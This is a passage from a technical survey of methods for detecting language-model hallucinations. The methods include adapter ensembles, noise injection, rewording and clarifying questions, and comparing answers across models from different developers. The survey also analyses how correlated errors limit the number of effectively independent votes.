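On six sets of multiple-choice questions, ensembles of five adapters were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single fine-tuned model, and they improved on it much more than Monte Carlo dropout did. The tests did not measure hallucination detection. The ensemble could also still be badly overconfident. On the science and maths part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it was right 41% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.40. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence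 was about 80%. Averaging five members' probabilities can give a figure that high only if most of them favour the same answer, so they must often have been wrong together.

### Hallucination tests

Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, made the members' separate parts even smaller. They adapted a method called BatchEnsemble, in which each member multiplies the shared weights instead of adding to them:

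W_i = U ⊙ (r_i s_iᵀ)

Here U is the shared matrix, and r_i and s_i are two lists of numbers for member i. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of U by one number from each list. The numbers in the lists start at random values around 1, which keeps each member close to the pretrained model. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, four separate models need 100 million numbers, while BatchEnsemble needs 25 million plus 40,000. A LoRA adapter also updates U during fine-tuning, and every member shares that update.

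The researchers fine-tuned a four-member ensemble of Mistral-7B this way on a single graphics processor. They then trained a classifier to predict hallucinations from the ensemble's entropy and its two parts. In the faithfulness test, the model received passages that did not contain the answer, and any response other than "I don't know" counted as a hallucination. In the factual test, wrong answers to MMLU questions counted as hallucinations. The table shows how often the classifier was right and how often the model itself answered MMLU questions correctly.

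| Method | Classifier, faithfulness | Classifier, facts | Model's own MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 97.8% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.5% | 73.9% | 44.6% |
| Four samples from one model | 92.1% | 69.6% | 56.3% |

BatchEnsemble did best on faithfulness but no better than ordinary sampling on facts. The 1.6-point gap between them could be chance because the test had only 1,000 questions. The LoRA ensemble detected factual errors best but made many more of them, which Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the strong regularisation they used to keep its adapters small.

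The advantage in faithfulness also disappeared when fine-tuning included only questions that the passages answered. All three methods then scored between 62% and 63% on unanswerable questions. Arteaga and colleagues suspect that current methods do not make the ensemble members diverse enough.

### Do fine-tuned copies share errors?

Fine-tuning on data that contain the right fact can correct a false belief, but it will then tend to correct the belief in every member. If the data don't mention the fact, nothing in the training pushes the members to disagree about it.

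Some evidence on shared errors comes from reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to score the quality of responses. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes an ensemble built from one pretrained model, in which each member gets a new random final layer and a different random selection of the training data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested whether this kind of variety is enough to avoid shared errors, by comparing reward models that share a pretraining run with reward models pretrained separately from different random seeds.

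One reward model selected the response it scored highest from a set, and other reward models then scored that response. Those from the same pretraining run as the first model overrated it, so they shared some of the first model's mistakes. Reward models from different runs agreed much less, and two of them gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. This suggests that fine-tuning alone doesn't produce much of the variety that separate pretraining provides, although scoring a response is a different task from recalling a fact.

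### Adding noise inside the model

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, altered a model without any training. Their method changes its activations, the numbers that each layer computes from its input:

1. Draw a list of random numbers between 0 and a limit α, such as 0.07.
2. Add these numbers to the activations in roughly the top third of the model's layers.
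3. Sample a complete answer at a temperature of 0.5, with the same noise at every token.
4. Repeat with new noise until there are ten answers.
5. Calculate the entropy of the answers.

All the altered layers receive the same noise, because separate noise in each layer could partly cancel out. On GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.77 without noise, 0.80 with separate noise and 0.83 with shared noise.

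The method has a Bayesian interpretation. Ideally, a prediction would average over every parameter setting ω, weighted by how plausible the training data D make it:

P(answer | x, D) = ∫ P(answer | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Nobody can calculate p(ω | D) for a large language model. Liu and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution that keeps most parameters at their trained values and shifts a few by random amounts of up to α. Adding noise to the activations has roughly the same effect as changing the biases, the constants a layer adds in its calculations. Each noisy answer therefore comes from a slightly different model.

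But the training data do not determine how large the shifts should be. Liu and colleagues chose α by testing several values on validation questions. The spread of answers is therefore better understood as measuring how easily the model's answer changes than how far plausible models disagree. The altered models also stay close to one trained model, and Fort and colleagues found that such variants of an image classifier made similar predictions.

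The table compares the same number of samples with and without noise, averaged over six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | AUROC, temperature only | AUROC, temperature and noise | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

More randomness alone does not explain the gain. On GSM8K, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 improved results, but raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1 without noise did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise helps more on maths and common sense because the models reason in several steps, so uncertainty can build up. The gain was smallest on trivia, where an error is more likely to come from a falsehood the model has learned than from a slip in reasoning.

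### Errors that survive the noise

Liu and colleagues did not test self-consistent errors separately. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) studied a similar group, which they call stubborn hallucinations. These are errors for which the model's output probabilities hardly change when small amounts of noise are added to the question's embedding, its numerical representation inside the model. Comparing answers from slightly altered copies of the model is unlikely to expose such an error, because nearly all the copies will give the same answer.

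Liew and colleagues therefore measure the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight changes that would make the model's answer more probable. Their score is

S = ‖g‖ × [1 − cos(g, g′)]

where g is the gradient for the original question, g′ is the gradient after adding noise to the embedding, and ‖g‖ is the size of g. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, so the score is high when the noise changes the direction a lot. The idea is that a fact learned in many contexts has broad support in the weights, while a memorised error has only fragile support.

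The test used only questions on which five samples at temperature 1 largely agreed. The gradient score had an average AUROC of 0.73 across two Llama models and three datasets, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. So a model's internal response to noise can help detect hallucinations even when its sampled answers largely agree.

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also flag rare facts, which a model may have memorised in the same fragile way. The method could also miss common misconceptions. If thousands of different documents repeat a falsehood, such as the claimed link between vaccines and autism, Liew and colleagues' hypothesis implies that the falsehood would have the same broad support as a fact and get a low score.

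Other methods look for signs of uncertainty inside one model. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds noise to the embeddings to find uncertain steps in a model's reasoning, and reports better results than a method that alters the weights. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) uses signals from the experts, which are specialised parts of some large models, and needs only one run. However, a model's experts learn together from the same data, so they are not independent in the way separately trained models are.

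### Clarifying the question

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and vary the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that Walha and colleagues later adopted. A language model writes several clarifications of a question, and the main model answers each clarified version several times. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify the United States and another France.

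As in Walha and colleagues' version, disagreement between answers to the clarified questions counts as a sign of ambiguity, because the model's knowledge stays the same and only the question's meaning changes.

Suppose the model always names one person for the United States and another for France. Total entropy is then 0.69, all of it from disagreement between the two versions. The result would be the same if the name for France were wrong, as long as the model repeated it in every sample. Clarification can therefore explain why answers vary, but it cannot detect a false belief that the model holds confidently.

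On 200 questions from AmbigQA, disagreement between clarifications identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. The AUROC reached 0.90 with the dataset's own clarifications. Hou and colleagues also tried to imitate an ensemble by giving GPT-3.5 five different sets of worked examples. The part of the entropy that should have reflected ambiguity had an AUROC of only 0.54, so changing the examples did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty as an ensemble does.

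### Rewording the question

A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so every version of a clear question should have the same correct answer. If a model's answers to these versions conflict, at least one is wrong, and its answer depends on the wording.

Rewording a question can expose some self-consistent errors. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that repeatedly answers no when asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" but correctly answers yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

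On a set of similar questions, comparing answers across rewordings raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99. But every number in the set was prime, and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves. A model that tended to answer yes to the reworded questions would also have scored well.

The benefit was less clear on ordinary questions. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, sampled eight answers to each of three paraphrases and calculated the entropy of all 24. They also introduced a new way to group answers by meaning. Averaged over two models and three question sets, the AUROC was 0.70 for ordinary semantic entropy, 0.70 with paraphrases alone, 0.77 with the new grouping alone and 0.79 with both.

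If a model's false belief does not depend on wording, paraphrasing the question will not change the answer. For example, a model that has learned the wrong birthplace for someone will probably give the same city whether the question is "Where was she born?" or "What is her birthplace?"

### What the substitutes cost

The table compares the extra cost of each method with that of ordinary sampling and of a true ensemble.

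| Method | Extra training | Extra memory | Work for each question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | None | None | About 10 answers | Text |
| Rewording | None | None | 10 to 24 answers, plus writing the paraphrases | Text |
| Clarification | None required | None | Several answers per clarification, plus writing the clarifications | Text |
| Noise injection | None | Almost none | About 10 answers | Activations |
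| Gradient score | None | Space for gradients | One answer and two gradient calculations | Gradients |
| BatchEnsemble | One fine-tuning run | Two short lists per member for each weight matrix | One answer per member, all generated together | Weights |
| LoRA ensemble | One fine-tuning run per member | About 30 MB per member for a 13-billion-parameter model | One answer per member | Weights |
| Separately trained models | One full training run per member | One full model per member | At least one answer per member | Weights |

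Noise injection is the easiest method to add for anyone who already runs a model and samples from it, and Liu and colleagues found that it caused no noticeable delay. People who use a commercial model through a text interface can only reword or clarify the question.

### Comparison with a separate model

Zhang and colleagues compared rewording the question with asking a separate model. They took answers from GPT-3.5, half of them wrong, and checked each against further answers from different sources. The table gives the AUROC on 250 questions from each of two datasets. The open models Guanaco-33B and Falcon-7B answered both the original questions and the rewordings.

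| Source of the further answers | HotpotQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, same question ten times | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5, ten rewordings | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Guanaco-33B | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 rewordings and Guanaco-33B | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Rewording beat plain resampling on both datasets with the same number of answers. A separate model, even one as small as Falcon-7B, did better still on HotpotQA, but both separate models did worse than rewording on NQ-Open. Zhang and colleagues link this difference to how well the separate model performs on each task compared with GPT-3.5. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain on HotpotQA came from independent training and how much from using a model better suited to those questions.

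## Does adding other models restore the missing signal?

Adding other models restores part of the missing signal. For the same total number of samples, sampling from several models usually detects more errors than sampling from one, as long as the models are about equally good. The gain is limited because models from different developers often give the same wrong answers.

Using models that companies have already trained avoids most of the work of building an ensemble and requires only the text of their answers. But unlike the members of a classic deep ensemble, these models differ in training data, design and ability, so it is harder to tell why comparing them works.

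### Comparing a model's answers with those of other models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how similar two answers are in meaning, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A model's own spread, A, is one minus the average similarity among its n answers:

A = 1 − (1/n²) Σ_j Σ_k s(r_j, r_k)

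where r_j and r_k are two of its answers and s is their similarity. The model's disagreement with a set of m comparison models, T, is one minus the average similarity between its answers and theirs:

T = 1 − (1/m) Σ_i (1/n²) Σ_j Σ_k s(r_j, q_ik)

where q_ik is answer k from model i. The difference between the two, E = T − A, shows how much less the model agrees with the others than with itself.

The researchers call A aleatoric uncertainty, E epistemic uncertainty and T total uncertainty. They describe T as the sum of A and E, but A cancels, so T equals the cross-model disagreement.

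Suppose the correct answer to a question is Paris, and the similarity between two answers is 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise.

| Model's answers | Other models' answers | Own spread (A) | Excess disagreement (E) | Total (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lyon | All Paris | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half Lyon, half Paris | All Paris | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All Paris | All Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All Lyon | All Lyon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

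The first row shows a self-consistent error, which a sampling check would miss but comparing it with the other models' answers reveals. In the second row, the model is guessing, yet E is zero because the model agrees with the others exactly as often as with itself. In the last row, every model makes the same mistake, and all three scores match those for a correct answer.

### Results with equal numbers of samples

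Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. To keep the number of samples equal, they calculated A from ten samples of one model and T from two samples of each of the five. The table shows the AUROC on eight of their ten datasets, averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | Own spread (A) | Excess disagreement (E) | Total (T) |
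|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous searches) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

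The total score had the highest average on every dataset. The 0.15 gain on HotpotQA is the most convincing of the large gains because the models got between 29% and 42% of those questions wrong. Each dataset had only 100 questions, and on CoQA and translation the models were right more than 90% of the time. One model made three errors on CoQA, so the large average gains there depend on very few wrong answers.

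Hallucination detection also improved for two commercial models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 is still not far above chance, which is 0.5.

Taking more samples from the same model helped less than adding other models. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, the average AUROC was 0.74 with five samples from one model and 0.77 with 20, but 0.89 with one sample from each of five models. The gain from using several models was much smaller in the main TriviaQA test, so its size is uncertain. Using noise-altered copies of a model as the comparison set produced smaller gains overall than using models from other developers.

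The comparison also helped detect confident errors. A sampling check treats nearly all of the 5% of answers with the lowest spread as safe, but among these, wrong answers had clearly higher excess disagreement than right ones.

### Why it works best when there is one right answer

Excess disagreement alone ranked answers worse than the model's own spread on seven of the ten datasets. This is partly because subtracting the spread removes the warning when a model is guessing, as in the Paris example. Excess disagreement works best when added to the model's own spread, since it mainly covers cases where that spread is low.

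The other reason is that models' answers can differ even when none of them is wrong. Two good summaries of an article may emphasise different points, and two people may explain a misconception in different but equally correct ways. Sampling checks have the same weakness on questions with many right answers, and comparing models can make it worse because each model tends to select and phrase things differently.

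A model can also be right when the others are wrong, and its correct answer then gets a high excess-disagreement score because it differs from theirs. Hamidieh and colleagues found that excess disagreement detected errors better on datasets where the models more often succeeded on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72). It detected them worse where the models had different strengths, measured by how much accuracy would rise if someone could always pick the right model (−0.72).

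The method therefore works best when there is one right answer, most of the models give it, and the rest give wrong answers that differ from each other. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, and comparing it with the others reduced its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

The researchers attribute the small gain on TruthfulQA to the variety of valid answers. Shared errors could also explain it, since models from different developers may have learned the same misconceptions.

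### Pooling the samples of a team

A system can also pool the answers of several models into a single set of samples, instead of checking one model against others. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, call such a team a consortium. Their method divides a fixed number of samples, usually 40, equally among the models. It then takes a majority vote among all the answers and uses the semantic entropy of those answers as the uncertainty score.

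The researchers drew their teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks in maths, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. They compared each team with each of its members alone, giving the single model all 40 samples. This is close to a fair test, which was missing when ensembles that included PaLM lost to 40 samples from PaLM alone.

Results depended heavily on which models were in the team. Till and colleagues rated each model's ability on separate questions. They called a team strong if its members averaged at least 70% on these questions, and well matched if the standard deviation of their scores was at most five points. The table shows the average change in AUROC compared with the team's best and median members.

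| Teams | Number of teams | Change from best member | Teams that beat their best member | Change from median member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 586 | +1.8% | 92% | +5.6% |
| Strong | 1,580 | +1.2% | 81% | +4.7% |
| Well matched | 928 | +0.9% | 68% | +5.4% |
| Chosen at random | 1,000 | −4.0% | 8% | +1.3% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 0.750 to about 0.764. Accuracy also rose among the strong, well-matched teams, by 1.3% over the best member and 3.7% over the median. The teams are overlapping combinations of the same 15 models, so 586 successes are much weaker evidence than they would be from 586 separate experiments.

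The team's best member is a demanding baseline, because the researchers picked it using the test results. A developer who doesn't know in advance which model suits a task will often do no better than the median member. Adding other models may help little when the developer already knows which one to use, and a badly chosen team can make results worse.

Weak models lower the AUROC by disagreeing with correct answers. In one team of weaker models, one member alone had an AUROC of 0.69, while the whole team had only 0.66. But the team's most confident answers were right more often than that member's most confident answers, and Till and colleagues found the same pattern in other teams. Such a team could still help a system that answers only when it is very confident.

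### Consulting a second model selectively

Asking a second model every question can take a lot of compute, especially if it is much larger than the first. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first asked whether a second model was necessary, then tried to limit the compute it required.

They recorded the similarities between one model's samples and trained a small neural network to predict errors from them. The network's performance is an estimate of the best result any check could get from those similarities. The best existing sampling checks already came close to this limit, so a better formula seems unlikely to help much. Adding the similarities between that model's answers and a second model's raised the estimated limit.

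Their method works in two stages:

1. Take ten samples from the first model and calculate their average disagreement.
2. If it is low, accept the answer. If it is high, flag the answer.
3. If it is in between, take ten samples from the second model and decide by how far they disagree with the first model's.

Adding Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the AUROC by at most about 0.10 on general-knowledge questions and trivia, and 0.07 on Google searches. The table shows the share of questions that had to go to the second model to get most of that gain.

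| Dataset | For 80% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 63% | 87% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 53% | 79% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 52% | 72% |

Hamidieh and colleagues object that this design accepts low-disagreement answers without checking them, even though a second model is most informative for those answers. A self-consistent error produces no disagreement, so it would reach the second stage only if the middle range extended down to zero. The figures in the table are consistent with this objection, since getting nearly the full gain meant consulting the second model on most questions. However, they don't show how many of the extra questions the first model had answered confidently.

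When computing power is limited, sending doubtful answers to the second model resolves many uncertain cases with little computation. To catch the errors that sampling checks miss, a system should also send it some of the most consistent answers.

### How many independent votes does a group provide?

A formula from survey sampling estimates how many voters with fully independent errors a group of models is worth.

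Score each model 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose every model's score has the same variance v and every pair of models has the same correlation r. The derivation, which *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, starts with the variance of the average of n scores. There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv:

Var(average) = [nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

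For independent voters, the variance would be v divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of voters:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Five models with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent voters. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r when the correlation stays positive (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026).

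| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 10 models | 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The correlation used in the formula has to be between the models' errors, not their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 between the outputs of five models, which gives 1.6 effective models under the formula. But accurate models agree because they are right, so using the correlation between outputs can make them look less independent than they are.

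The effective number of voters also doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes this point with voters who sometimes all copy one shared vote, at random, and otherwise vote independently. In the earlier example, 15% of questions fooled all five networks and each network was wrong 30% of the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.41, so they count as 1.9 voters, and their majority was wrong 18.5% of the time. Five copying voters with the same error rate and correlation would have a majority that is wrong 22% of the time. With a very large number of voters the order reverses, and the majority's error rate approaches 15% for the networks and 12% for the copying voters.

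The formula also doesn't account for whether the models' wrong answers match, which matters for detecting hallucinations. It counts two models as failing together if both are wrong, even when their answers differ. A vote might not recover the right answer in that case, but the disagreement would still be a warning. Comparing the models fails to reveal the error when both give the same wrong answer.

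In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors would raise this to at most about 2.6.

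The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). A simulation of independent judges with similar error rates predicted about 94%. On two other datasets, the majority vote did worse than the best single model.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of those items they all chose the same wrong label. On the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement would have given a warning. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

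These figures may exaggerate the problem for factual questions. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an unclear sentence. Wrong answers also match more easily with only three labels than they would in open-ended text.

### Shared mistakes across developers

John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar problem in ordinary software in 1986. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate authors can make errors in the same places because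 some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

Language models from different developers also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
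| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages are rates of agreement, so they can't replace r in the formula for effective voters. Random choice is also a low standard, because question writers often include a tempting wrong option. Still, if most models choose that option, comparing their answers would fail to flag the error.

On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points. Models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so choosing models from different companies reduced the agreement only slightly.

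A different brand name doesn't always indicate a different model. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

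similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that answers sampled from the two models match. The chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would match. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65.3% of the time by chance, mostly because both are right. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

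Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models. If the trend continues, adding a second model will become less useful as models improve.

Yet in Till and colleagues' experiments, strong models gained more than weak ones from being teamed with other models. The researchers suggest that two effects compete. Stronger models make more similar mistakes, which weakens the team, but a strong model may also repeat its own mistakes more consistently, which weakens the single-model check even more. All the models they tested are well behind those of late 2026, so it is unclear which effect is larger now.

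Comparing models should also expose more errors on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice tests, because wrong answers are less likely to match. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, a Llama model shared only 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors, though the two figures measure different things.

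### Different seeds, data and developers

Models can be independent to different degrees. The table lists what two sets of answers may share and which errors comparing them could expose.

| What differs | What stays the same | Errors that a comparison can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The whole model | Errors the model is unsure about |
| Random seed in training | Data and design | Errors that depend on chance in training |
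| Training data | Possibly the design | Falsehoods found in only one dataset |
| Developer | Much of the public web | Falsehoods and training faults particular to one developer |

Language models trained with different seeds are the closest equivalent of a classic deep ensemble. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Each seed changed the starting parameters and the order of the data, but the training text was the same. On science questions, agreement between the answers of same-size models with different seeds was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

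So chance in training can change many of a small model's answers. But the comparison included both right and wrong answers, and the researchers did not test whether disagreement revealed hallucinations.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied what such an ensemble can and cannot reveal. They started from a model's avoidable loss, the part of its prediction error that a perfect predictor would not have. For an ensemble, the average avoidable loss of the members splits into two parts:

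members' avoidable loss = loss removed by combining them + avoidable loss of the combination

The first part is called visible because it comes from disagreement. The second part is invisible because it includes any error that all the members share.

Both parts shrink as models grow. The researchers estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the visible part by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and the invisible part by 32% to 53%. An ensemble of larger models would therefore disagree less but reveal a larger share of the gaps in its members' knowledge. This partly answers Kirsch's concern that disagreement could vanish in very large models. The exact share is uncertain because nobody knows how well a perfect predictor of text would do.

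In the larger public models, disagreement also indicated missing knowledge better than a single model's entropy did. The researchers estimated missing knowledge from the distance to a fixed reference model. They measured next-token predictions, so the result may not apply to whole answers.

They also measured how much disagreement disappears when models share part of their training. Two models that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than two trained fully separately. Adding LoRA adapters to a shared model late in training produced a quarter to half as much disagreement as continuing to train all its parameters from the same point. This helps explain why altered copies of a model recreate so little of an ensemble's disagreement.

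By contrast, the choice of which random element of training to vary matters less. Changing the data order as well as the starting parameters increased disagreement by only about 4%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) similarly found that changing either one alone provided most of the benefit of combining language models.

Changing the random seed does little to protect against false training data. If thousands of documents repeat a falsehood, every member of the ensemble trains on them. Classic deep ensembles had the same limitation, since their networks also shared one dataset.

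Switching from ensembles to single-model sampling therefore did not remove protection against shared falsehoods, because ensembles had not provided it. Models from different developers could in principle do better than a classic ensemble, because one developer may filter out a falsehood that another leaves in its training data. It is hard to say how much better, because neither study isolates the effect of training data. The members of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' main ensembles differed in seed, while Kim and colleagues' models differed in many ways at once.

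### Is the second model different or just better?

A second model can improve error detection simply because it is more accurate. Xue and colleagues consider the extreme case of a second model that is always right. The share of the first model's answers to a question that match the second model's answer is then the first model's accuracy on that question. The second model serves as an answer key, whether or not it was trained independently.

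Several results show that the strength of the added model matters. Llama-3-70B was the best second model in Xue and colleagues' tests when computing power was not a constraint. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues got larger gains for Mistral-7B from larger comparison models. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a larger model from the same family provided most of the gain that a larger model from another family did.

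But weaker models also helped, and their benefit can't come from greater overall ability. Mistral-7B's AUROC improved even when its only comparison model was less than half its size. Qwen2.5-32B benefited from comparison with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Xue and colleagues' tests, a weaker second model worked best when the system used it on only some questions, presumably because its own errors did harm when it had too much influence.

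A model that is weaker overall may still have learned particular facts that a stronger one has not. The best model scored 90.5% on the Colombian law questions, but 98.4% of the questions were each answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models. A simple majority vote could not use this knowledge and scored only 84.3%. Some of the apparent benefit of diversity therefore comes from better knowledge on individual questions.

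For a user, the relevant comparison is with the best available model, because anyone who can consult a stronger model could have asked it the question in the first place. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues similarly note that an ensemble of unequal models may improve on its average member without improving on its best one. In Till and colleagues' strong, well-matched teams, the average AUROC gain was 5.6% over the median member but only 1.8% over the best. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit could therefore come from choosing the best member over the median one.

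The remaining 1.8% is the clearest evidence that diversity itself helps, since the best member had the same number of samples as the whole team, but it doesn't show which kind of diversity helped. To find out, researchers would have to compare groups of equally accurate models that differ only in seed, only in data or only in developer, with the same number of samples from each group.
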